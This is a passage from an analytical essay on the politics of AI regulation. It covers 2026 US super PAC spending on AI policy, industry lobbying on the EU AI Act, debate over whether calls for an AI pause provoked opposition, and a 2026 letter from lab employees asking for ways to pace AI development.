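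The side that supports AI regulation has a similar structure, except that a non-profit, Public First Action, sits at the top. It funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and a third that supports both parties. As a non-profit, Public First Action does not have to name its donors, even though its side campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

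Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic stipulated that its money must not pay for electioneering. Koltai's figures suggest that the group could comply, because it gave its super PACs about $24 million and had raised $40 million from other donors. But if Anthropic pays for the staff and the policy advertisements, the group can spend more of its other donations on candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own, without that restriction.

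Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, appeared in June 2026 explicitly to counter Leading the Future. Its backers include technology workers and, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), union members and AI safety researchers. Shaunna Thomas, a progressive organiser, founded the group, which campaigns on workers' rights and the political power of billionaires as well as AI safety. In mid-July it had only about $400,000 in the bank, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), though it later spent over $1 million on congressional races.

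The election money does not divide neatly between industry and the public, because Anthropic is itself one of the largest AI companies and expects to sell its models under whatever rules Congress writes. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic, with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz's founders, among a few donors who together gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The Center objects to so few people having so much influence, whichever rules they prefer.

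### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for the House in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. In advertising paid for by the same donors, American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's arms also took opposite attitudes to Trump in their Texas advertisements for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred.

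This makes sense if the aim is to elect friendly politicians. Voters in a Republican primary care more about Trump than about preemption, and a candidate who wins with the network's help will know who paid. But an election won this way is very weak evidence of what voters think of AI. It also doesn't resemble the campaign of doubt that Seth Baum had foreseen.

### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a computer scientist and member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for the House of Representatives in New York's 12th district in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so Democratic that whoever wins the party's primary effectively wins the seat.

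Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written one of the strictest AI laws in the country and was campaigning for mandatory safety tests and a possible kill switch for dangerous models. If he lost, other state legislators might hesitate to propose similar laws. He was also a convenient target because he was already likely to lose, which gave the group a good chance of being able to claim credit for his defeat. At the time, his odds of winning on the prediction market Kalshi were only 10 per cent, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

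Think Big spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose contracts with the immigration authorities are unpopular with Democrats, and for taking donations from Palantir employees. They also criticised his support from rival super PACs. Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir, so Think Big plainly chose the Palantir attack for its effect on Democratic voters and not because the donors objected to the company.

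The attacks drew money to Bores's side, and his supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. Public First's network spent about $15 million to support him. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, added $3.3 million, and DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people connected to effective altruism, added $2.5 million. Employees of AI companies gave more than $450,000 directly to his campaign.

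Bores's main opponent, Micah Lasher, had worked for both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind Lasher, more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores.

Lasher won on 23 June with about 39 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* reports that Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10.8 per cent.

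Leading the Future could say that Bores, the candidate it had targeted, lost. Some observers thought its attacks had only made him famous. His odds on Kalshi rose to 31 per cent on the day before the vote, but Lasher's also rose, from 61 per cent to 68. Both men gained as the other candidates' odds fell, so this is poor evidence that the attacks helped Bores. The polls are slightly better evidence, since he was nine points behind in April and within four points in May, but by then his supporters were also spending heavily.

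Lasher's win was an odd result for the industry to celebrate, because he had campaigned for a national moratorium on building data centres and Bores had not. Lasher also said in his victory speech that he would take no cues from either of the two big AI companies. According to Encode AI, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores. Its statement on election night did not mention Bores by name.

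### Who won in November

In the days after the general election on 3 November, Bloomberg News reported in an early count, carried by NDTV Profit, that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it supported had won. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates had won.

Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation, had won 85 per cent of its races, compared with 59 per cent for Public First. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, including the Senate race in Mississippi, so its win rate could rise to 90 per cent.

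A donor who supports only favourites can win nearly every time without changing any result. News reports identified four Leading the Future candidates whose races were hard fought and have been decided. Jared Moskowitz kept his seat in Florida, but Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina lost, a win rate of 25 per cent. In the network's other decided races, 40 of 42 candidates won, or 95 per cent.

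Four races are too few for a precise measurement, and they are not all of the close ones. White had enough data on Fairshake to compare its record in competitive races with its record elsewhere. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56 per cent), for an overall rate of 91 per cent. Ten days after the election, she reported that AI and crypto super PACs together showed the same pattern, and that most of their spending in competitive races had backed losing candidates.

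Whether a race counts as competitive depends on when it is rated. White, in *Election results*, calls a race competitive if forecasters rate it as a toss-up or as leaning to one side. In the spring, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described Flint's district as reliably Republican, so Leading the Future probably thought it was helping to choose the next member for a safe seat.

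Win rates also don't reflect how much was spent on each race. Public First presumably counts Bores as one of its seven losses, although it spent almost a quarter of its total on him. Leading the Future opposed Bores, so its win rate excludes his race, even though his defeat was the network's most expensive success.

Some of Public First's winners matter more than its average suggests. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Public First had sent $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's 2024 AI law, won the state's 8th district. Rutinel's win is a stronger test of voters because his district had changed parties at the previous election, while Wiener's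 is safely Democratic.

Reports of the total spending differ, mostly because they count different things.

| Count | Groups wanting lighter rules | Groups wanting stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC, filings to 20 October | About $26 million in primaries and $8 million in general elections | $32.1 million in primaries and $6.9 million in general elections |
| The Intercept, filings to 26 October | $7.4 million in general elections | $1.1 million in general elections, for Public First alone |
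| Bloomberg News, after the election | At least $54 million in all, for Leading the Future | Over $63 million in all, by Public First's own account |

CNBC's figures, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, cover only money spent for or against federal candidates. Bloomberg's totals probably also include state races, policy advertising and running costs. CNBC's figure for supporters of stricter rules covers several groups, while The Intercept's covers only Public First, which explains part of the gap between the two.

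### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future spent heavily in only one contested general election, backing Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Published figures for the network's spending on Graham range from just over $2 million to $4.8 million. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites WIRED for the lowest figure, which covers only American Mission. TechCrunch's $4.8 million also includes spending by Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network. Bloomberg's figure of more than $4.1 million may be an earlier total, because super PACs report to the FEC daily in the last weeks of a campaign.

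*Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in Politico, attributes the whole $4.8 million to Building the Future, but TechCrunch's account fits the other evidence better. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October, and that 31 per cent of it went to Graham's race, the only competitive one it spent money on. That comes to about $2.3 million, close to what WIRED reported for American Mission. Building the Future would then have spent roughly $2.5 million.

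### Why the money stayed out of close races

Outside South Carolina, both networks largely avoided the contests that would decide control of Congress. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC records that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, The Intercept). Public First had spent nothing on general elections until a few days earlier.

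Sledge's interviewees thought the networks had discovered how much the public disliked AI. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen said the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and automation. A poll commissioned by Guardrails Alliance in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio found that about three quarters of likely voters would be less inclined to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC was helping. People often tell pollsters that they disapprove of money in politics and then vote for the candidate who has it, but a candidate in a close race still has good reason to avoid being associated with an AI super PAC.

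Leading the Future gave a more ordinary reason. According to TechCrunch, it considered money more effective in primaries, where it could make a little-known candidate familiar and influence that candidate's views on AI early. This is sensible and consistent with what the group had done from the start. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries and only one had lost, CNBC reported. That candidate was Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, where Public First's Democratic arm had spent about $1 million against him, according to Fortune (2026).

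Both networks also favoured primaries in safe seats because they wanted good relations with both parties, a reason neither had much interest in publicising. A group that spends $20 million to help Republicans take the Senate will find Democrats less willing to meet it afterwards, and spending on safe-seat primaries carries much less of that risk.

Leading the Future also began to lose donors. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million gift. Conway distanced himself in October and said he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network still had more than $20 million when the campaign ended, so a shortage of cash can't explain the retreat.

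The public's dislike of AI probably explains why the networks did not change their strategy in the autumn, when they still had money. It explains less about why that strategy had favoured primaries and likely winners from the start.

### What the voters rejected

Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Bores said that siding with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Leading the Future pointed to the many winning candidates it had backed and said it would spend again in 2028.

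The national swing to the Democrats makes Carson's claim hard to test. If voters were punishing opponents of AI regulation, the Republicans whom Public First supported should have done better than those whom Leading the Future supported. But Stan reports that Fortune found most Republicans backed by either side lost in the closest races. In Florida, for example, Public First's Republican arm spent more than $1.5 million to help Scott Singer win his primary, but he then lost to Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported. Candidates' parties seem to have mattered much more than which AI group supported them.

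AI may have contributed to the swing. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Politico that her party's message on AI had put voters off and that talk of beating China had not resonated with the voters it needed to reach. In exit polls, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. On the same day, voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

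Someone who votes against a data centre may be thinking about electricity bills, water or noise, and may have no opinion on whether an AI developer should publish its safety tests. Andrews campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. Her victory shows that a Democrat could attack the technology industry and win in South Carolina, but it is weak evidence that voters want the kind of rules that Bores and Wiener had written.

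It is also unclear how much loyalty the industry's spending bought. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Public First had also run advertisements for him. McAdams, one of the network's largest beneficiaries, won in Utah and called for federal guardrails. Politicians can accept an industry's help and still follow their voters, particularly when those voters feel strongly.

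Fairshake's record suggests that the threat has weakened too. Sherrod Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026 and won, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out.

Leading the Future may need the threat less than its critics think, because blocking a law takes fewer votes than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate, and the Democrats may still need a few Republicans to reach 60.

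## Whether calls for restraint caused the opposition

Advocates of AI restraint faced almost no organised opposition before 2023, but by 2026 they faced lobbyists, super PACs and a hostile president. Their own calls for restraint may have provoked this. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* described the hostility as a response to people who had become famous by warning of extinction, partly through letters calling for a pause. But AI also became a large industry in these years, and large industries usually acquire lobbyists.

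The claim that calls for restraint caused the opposition needs four premises:

- Before the calls, hardly anyone had organised against restraint.
- After the calls, opponents organised.
- They were reacting to the calls and not to something else that happened at about the same time.
- Without the calls, the opposition would have been absent or much weaker.

Opponents organised after 2023. It is harder to tell whether they were reacting to calls for restraint, partly because such calls can provoke opposition in two ways. A call can anger or frighten the people who hear it, or it can persuade a politician to write a bill that companies then fight because it would cost them money.

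The advice for advocates depends on whether their warnings or their bills provoke the opposition. If the warnings do, advocates could avoid much of it by speaking more carefully. If the bills do, advocates can avoid opposition only by making no progress, since a movement tends to attract a counter-movement once it shows signs of success.

### Lobbying on the EU's AI Act

Europe offers the best test of timing, because companies were lobbying there well before the pause letter of 29 March 2023. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban a few uses of AI, set strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and leave most others alone. The proposal did not cover general-purpose systems, which people can use for almost anything. In 2022 the French government, then chairing the negotiations between member states, proposed requiring the developers of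 such systems to assess them too.

*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) describes the companies' response, using documents obtained under freedom of information laws. Google complained to the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to developers. In July 2022, Google argued that general-purpose systems were not themselves high-risk, and that complying with some of the rules would be "difficult or impossible". Microsoft told the Czech government, which chaired the negotiations next, that the law needed no special section on these systems. Both companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever put a model to a risky use, such as a firm that built a hiring tool with it. Their argument had some merit, since a developer cannot foresee every use, but a small firm that rents a model can do little about flaws in its training.

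OpenAI joined in June 2022, when three of its employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, they worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. In a white paper that September the company asked officials to do the following:

- Drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work.
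- Let developers update a model quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first.
- Exempt minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It placed a smaller set of duties on the developers of "foundation models", meaning powerful models trained on large amounts of data. It is unclear how much OpenAI influenced this, because Google and Microsoft had asked for similar things. OpenAI told Perrigo it had written the paper at the request of policymakers.

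Members of the European Parliament and business interests held at least 565 meetings on the AI Act, according to Schyns's report, as cited in Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. The report came out in February 2023, so all of these meetings took place before the pause letter.

The lobbying then intensified. In *Byte by byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that had published Schyns's report, counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered between January and mid-October 2023, with a peak of 67 in March. The pause letter is unlikely to explain the peak, because it appeared on 29 March, when only three working days of the month remained. Corporate Europe Observatory links the peak to a proposal that month by the two members leading the Parliament's work on the law, who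 wanted to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its view of how much the lobbying achieved calls for more caution than its count of meetings.

After the letter, the companies made much the same requests as before, but in more detail. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts, and Google wanted rules only for the most capable models in high-risk uses. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles.

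The most revealing case is France, which proposed rules for general-purpose systems in 2022 but in 2023 called the European Parliament's rules for foundation models too strict. Mistral had launched in the meantime, with a former French digital minister as an adviser, and the government hoped it would become a European rival to OpenAI. France now had a company that the rules could hurt, which explains the reversal much better than anything advocates of a pause had said.

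The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory complains in *Coded for Privileged Access* that the deal severely weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose AI and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. The law did keep some binding duties for the most powerful models. Companies continued to lobby, and Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports allegations that the Commission adopted the industry's arguments when it later planned to reopen the law. In July 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

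The AI Act is a form of restraint because it attaches conditions to AI development, and companies did resist it. But the European record counts against the narrower claim that the letters of 2023, or warnings about extinction, set off the resistance. More than a hundred non-profits had asked for a stricter law to protect fundamental rights, and companies fought the rules anyway.

### What the letters changed

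Effective accelerationism also began ten months before the pause letter. Its founders were reacting to effective altruism, so earlier arguments about the danger of AI helped provoke them. But most of the movement's growth came after the letters, when Marc Andreessen and other investors began supporting it.

The best evidence that calls for restraint caused the opposition is Andreessen's statement that alarm in Washington prompted his first essay on AI. He is only one man, but his investment firm later helped pay for the campaign against SB 1047 and for Leading the Future. He also had reasons to oppose costly rules even without warnings about extinction. The warnings probably made him speak earlier and more angrily than he would have otherwise.

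### What the opponents spent money on

The opponents' largest known campaigns were against measures more modest than a pause. Companies fought European duties on developers, a California bill on testing and liability, and state laws that mostly required companies to disclose information. If calls for a pause had provoked the opposition, one might expect the opponents to have spent their money fighting a pause, although lobbying records don't divide spending by proposal.

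Leading the Future's most expensive campaign was against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, which by the time of the primary no longer banned the release of any model. Bores also wanted stricter federal rules, but the winner, Micah Lasher, wanted to stop the building of data centres. A network that mainly feared a halt to AI would have had some reason to worry about Lasher.

These choices do not show that companies would mind a pause less than a disclosure law. Suppose a pause would cost a company $10 billion but has one chance in a thousand of becoming law, while a disclosure law would cost it $100 million and has an even chance. The expected loss is $10 million from the pause and $50 million from the disclosure law. The company should worry more about the disclosure law, though it would hate the pause far more. I made these numbers up, but

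 the same reasoning applies to any drastic proposal that has little chance of passing. A demand that nobody is about to enact attracts little money, which fits Seth Baum's expectation that companies would act once rules threatened their profits.

People who blame the pause campaign can argue that opponents fought modest rules because they expected a ban to follow. Opponents in California had some grounds for expecting one, since the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement co-sponsored SB 1047. But xAI and the Justice Department also attacked Colorado's law on discrimination and Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude pictures, and neither law looks like a step towards banning superintelligence.

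### The reasons they gave

A proper count of the opponents' reasons would have to cover thousands of letters, speeches and posts. Nine prominent examples give a rough idea.

| Who and when | Main reasons | Blamed "doomers", safety talk or effective altruism? |
|---|---|---|
| Founders of e/acc, 2022 | Growth, and distrust of central control | Yes |
| Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to EU officials, 2022 | Duties should depend on how people use a model | No |
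| Andreessen's essay, June 2023 | The benefits of AI, and the risk that rules protect large companies | Yes |
| 150 European companies, 2023 | Compliance costs, and falling behind the United States | No |
| OpenAI on SB 1047, August 2024 | Slower innovation, engineers leaving, and a preference for federal rules | No |
| Fei-Fei Li on SB 1047, August 2024 | Harm to universities, small companies and open models | No |
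| JD Vance in Paris, February 2025 | Economic opportunity, and foreign rules on American companies | Partly, as "hand-wringing about safety" |
| David Sacks on Anthropic, October 2025 | Harm to start-ups, and rules that serve one company | Yes, as "fear-mongering" |
| Trump's order on state laws, December 2025 | Conflicting state rules | No |

Three of the nine statements clearly blame people who warn about AI, and Vance's partly does. The proportion means little because the sample is small and covers only well-known statements, but the audiences are more informative. Those three were essays and posts for general or sympathetic readers, whereas companies writing to officials talked about costs and drafting. China came up often in American speeches but was not the main argument in the European documents.

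People choose reasons to suit their audience, so a company that resents activists may complain only about costs. It therefore helps to look at what made opponents stop. Meta fought SB 1047 but called SB 53 a positive step. SB 53 had lighter rules, but the same senator wrote both bills and Encode sponsored both. Sacks is an exception, because he kept attacking Anthropic after California passed SB 53.

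### Profits, China, Trump and crypto

Growing profits explain why companies lobbied in Brussels before most people had heard of the subject, and why France changed its position once it had Mistral to protect. In Washington, the number of organisations lobbying on AI roughly quadrupled between 2022 and 2024 as the industry grew. But profits do not explain why pseudonymous posters took up the cause for fun, or why academics with no stake in an AI company objected to SB 1047. They also do not determine which side a company takes, since Anthropic sells much the same product as OpenAI and gave $40 million to a group that wants stricter rules.

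Rivalry with China explains why the opposition appealed to politicians who owned no AI shares, particularly after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. This explanation fits the Trump administration's chip sales to China less well, and it does little to explain the European lobbying of 2022, when the companies mostly argued about whether developers or their customers should bear the burden.

The change of administration accounts for the sudden reversals of 2025, including the end of Biden's reporting rules and Trump's order against state AI laws. It cannot explain earlier events, such as a Democratic governor's veto of SB 1047. The dispute over AI may also have contributed to the change of administration. When Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, they gave Biden's AI policy as one reason, along with cryptocurrency and taxes. Biden's order on AI followed a year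 of public warnings, so those warnings may have helped a little to move these investors towards Trump.

Leading the Future copied the form of its election spending from the crypto industry's Fairshake. The investors already wanted to fight AI rules, and crypto's success only showed them a way to do it.

Together, these explanations account for most of the opposition's money and timing, but they explain less of its contempt for AI safety advocates. Companies can oppose a reporting rule without calling its supporters members of a doomsday cult. The advocates' talk of extinction, their close friendships and their rich donors gave opponents something more personal to attack.

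### Nanotechnology and climate policy

Nanotechnology shows that a warning can turn scientists against the people who give it, even when no law is imminent. In a 1986 book, the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, and warned that self-copying versions might spread out of control. Bill Joy drew on Drexler's work in his April 2000 essay. Three months earlier, President Bill Clinton had announced a federal nanotechnology programme worth about $500 million, so researchers had new funding to protect.

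Many of them distanced themselves from Drexler. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and a leading supporter of the programme, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's machines were physically impossible. In a published exchange two years later he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Most of the federal money went to materials, chemistry and electronics, and very little went to the machines Drexler had imagined.

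Joy's essay was not the only cause of the opposition to Drexler. Some scientists had dismissed his ideas in the 1990s, and Smalley could have held his technical objections for purely scientific reasons. But the episode resembles what Nick Bostrom and Steven Byrnes later feared for AI, that researchers would treat a warning as an attack on their field. Nanotechnology researchers did not need a large campaign against Drexler, because they could leave him out.

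Opposition to climate policy developed differently. Scientists had warned the American government about carbon dioxide by 1965, and industry did little to organise against them for more than twenty years. In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming had begun, and governments set up an international panel to assess the evidence. Oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989. In 1997, while governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on rich countries' emissions, industry groups spent about $13 million on advertising against it. The coalition closed in the early 2000s, after President George W. Bush rejected the treaty.

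In the climate case, the warnings mattered mainly because they brought regulation closer. If Hansen had been quieter, the opposition might have come later, but any serious limit on emissions would still have threatened the same companies.

The opposition to AI safety resembles the opposition to climate policy more than the dispute over nanotechnology. Companies organised when specific rules were imminent, and they found allies among people who disliked regulation on principle. The resemblance is imperfect, because the heads of leading AI companies publicly acknowledged the danger, and one of those companies now funds the opposition to AI safety. Nanotechnology is the better guide to how researchers might react. But Drexler's critics could exclude him because he had little support among leading chemists, whereas Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warn about AI's dangers, are among the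 most respected people in the field.

### Belrose on why a pause would backfire

People arguing about backlash often cite critics of the advocates' strategy, but some of those critics were making a different point. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a government-imposed pause would make AI more dangerous, not that calling for one would create an opposing lobby.

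She argued that researchers learn to make AI safe by testing their ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would leave them with models no stronger than GPT-4. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no such models and, in her view, produced mostly useless theory. She overstates her case with that comparison, since researchers would still have GPT-4 to study during a pause.

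She also expected that a pause would be national, so work would move to countries with weaker rules, and that it would not cover chip development. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years. Developers could train far stronger models as soon as a ten-year pause ended, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to correct its faults. This is a serious objection to a long pause, but at the same rate, computing power for a given sum would grow by only about 15 per cent in six months, the minimum pause that the 2023 letter asked for.

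On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, one reader disputed Belrose's view that supporters of a pause bear the burden of proof, arguing that most technologies pose almost no risk of catastrophe. Another critic defended a pause as a temporary measure until countries could agree on stronger rules. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose replied that calling a pause temporary does not show that an international agreement would follow.

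She came closest to the backlash prediction in one item in a list of consequences, where she expected the question of when to end a pause to become a culture war. No government has imposed a pause, so her prediction has not been tested.

### Landau-Taylor on the "failed strategy"

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, also blamed the advocates, but for inspiring people to build AI rather than for an anti-regulation lobby. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that they did this by telling everyone how powerful AI would be. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky's arguments partly inspired OpenAI's founders, and Open Philanthropy gave the company $30 million in 2017. Landau-Taylor says that he raised this danger with leading advocates in 2013 and that they already knew the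 argument.

He expected the mistake to happen again in Washington. If advocates convinced the government that AI was supremely powerful, he wrote, the government would take over the research for military purposes rather than stop it. So far the government has mostly encouraged private companies instead, though it has also become much more interested in AI as a source of national power.

His history suggests that the advocates did cause the opposition, but indirectly. They helped to create OpenAI, whose president later helped to pay for Leading the Future. But their excitement about what AI could do attracted the founders more than any call for restraint did. Even without OpenAI, Google would have had an AI business to defend.

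Landau-Taylor saw no reason to think delay would help, because he thought American institutions were getting worse. Several readers replied that delay was mainly meant to give technical safety research more time, and that such research accumulates even if governments decline. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, one commenter partly agreed with him and blamed poor decisions by safety leaders, such as the attempt to remove Sam Altman. The commenter still favoured slower development, because it would give people time to respond to early accidents.

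### Ngo on power and the reaction to it

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, came closest to making the causal claim. During the 2023 debate over a pause, he worried that campaigning for one could make AI safety more like environmentalism, with a wider reach but less appeal to the most capable researchers. He wanted campaigners to look for approaches that would keep those researchers interested, but did not ask them to stop campaigning.

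The following year, in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024), he offered a more general explanation. He described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to increase its own power, whatever its motives. It raises money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and prefers to give jobs and grants to people who share its concerns. He argued that outsiders resist because they cannot easily check its motives. He listed several kinds of backlash, including hostile journalism and an accelerationist movement focused on open-source AI.

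This fits some of the evidence well. Bayeslord, one of the founders of e/acc, had worried about Sam Bankman-Fried's political influence, and Politico reported in 2023 on who was paying for congressional staff. But Ngo thought work that informs the public looks less like a bid for power, so on his account a public letter should provoke less resistance than quietly placing allies in government. If he is right, relying on insiders instead of public calls for restraint could make the opposition worse.

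Ngo gave examples of backlash but did not test his explanation against others. Companies would have fought the AI Act even if nobody in AI safety had sought a government job. A commenter on his essay later argued that AI was bound to divide Americans along party lines once it became a major political issue, and that Ngo had underestimated how hard this would be to avoid. Ngo's emphasis has since changed. In a later comment, he wrote that the most important lesson of the past decade was how AI companies had captured "AI safety". On that view, advocates had trusted the companies too much, which is nearly the opposite of antagonising them.

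### Without the letters of 2023

Even if nobody had published the pause letter or the extinction statement, ChatGPT would have made AI famous, and companies would have lobbied against the European rules they had been fighting since 2022. American states would have written laws on discrimination, fake images and children's use of chatbots, and investors would have had Fairshake's example to copy. An industry super PAC would probably have appeared by 2026 anyway (perhaps a three-in-four chance).

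Without the calls for restraint, Andreessen might have waited longer to write, and e/acc might have remained a small online joke. Biden's order and the Bletchley summit might have dealt less with extreme risks. SB 1047 might have been much weaker or might never have existed. The investors, start-ups and academics who opposed it would then have had less reason to work together in 2024, though they might have done so later over another state's law.

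These guesses are uncertain because the letters were not the only warnings. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and journalists would have reported his views without any letter. The letters may also have won over officials who would otherwise have listened only to companies. In April 2023 several members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act said publicly that they shared some of the pause letter's concerns. Without the letters, there might have been less opposition, but also less official support for regulation.

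## AI companies and researchers who came to support restraint

Scott Alexander warned in 2022 that the safety movement could lose its friends inside the AI companies if it agitated for slower AI. Advocates called for a pause anyway in 2023, and over the next two years several companies came to oppose rules like those the advocates had wanted. But in the summer of 2026 more than a thousand of their employees asked the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of AI, and by September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to do so.

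### Licensing and the retreat from it

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and revoke licences where necessary. Microsoft endorsed licensing in a policy paper nine days later, and Dario Amodei asked senators in July for a system of testing and audits. Google, however, told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. OpenAI's support also had limits. A week after his testimony, Altman said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he took this back two days later.

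OpenAI's letter of 21 August 2024 against SB 1047 was the first clear sign of a retreat, although the company still wanted Congress to act. In its submission to the White House on 13 March 2025, OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state laws. On 8 May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead, although two years earlier he had proposed licensing, which is a form of government approval.

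The companies also loosened their own rules. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without similar protections. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards fell behind and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

The timing is consistent with Alexander's warning, but the companies' stated reasons are not. They cited China, conflicting state laws and careless rivals, not insults from activists. Anthropic, which had more allies in the safety movement than any other large developer, also supported SB 53 and opposed the moratorium on state laws in the same period.

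### The July letter

In early June 2026, before the summer's accidents, Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement and said the world needed a way to slow or pause AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country stopped on the same terms. OpenAI took a different position that week, saying that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

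On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and soon had more than 1,200, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for everyone to slow down together.

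The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for much less than the 2023 pause letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories asked only for the means to slow down later, although Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described the letter as a request to slow down.

The signatories also disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate to slow a "deadly race". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that the resulting rules would not become excessive. The number of signatures therefore shows how many people wanted a way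 to slow AI development, but gives little indication of how many would use it today.

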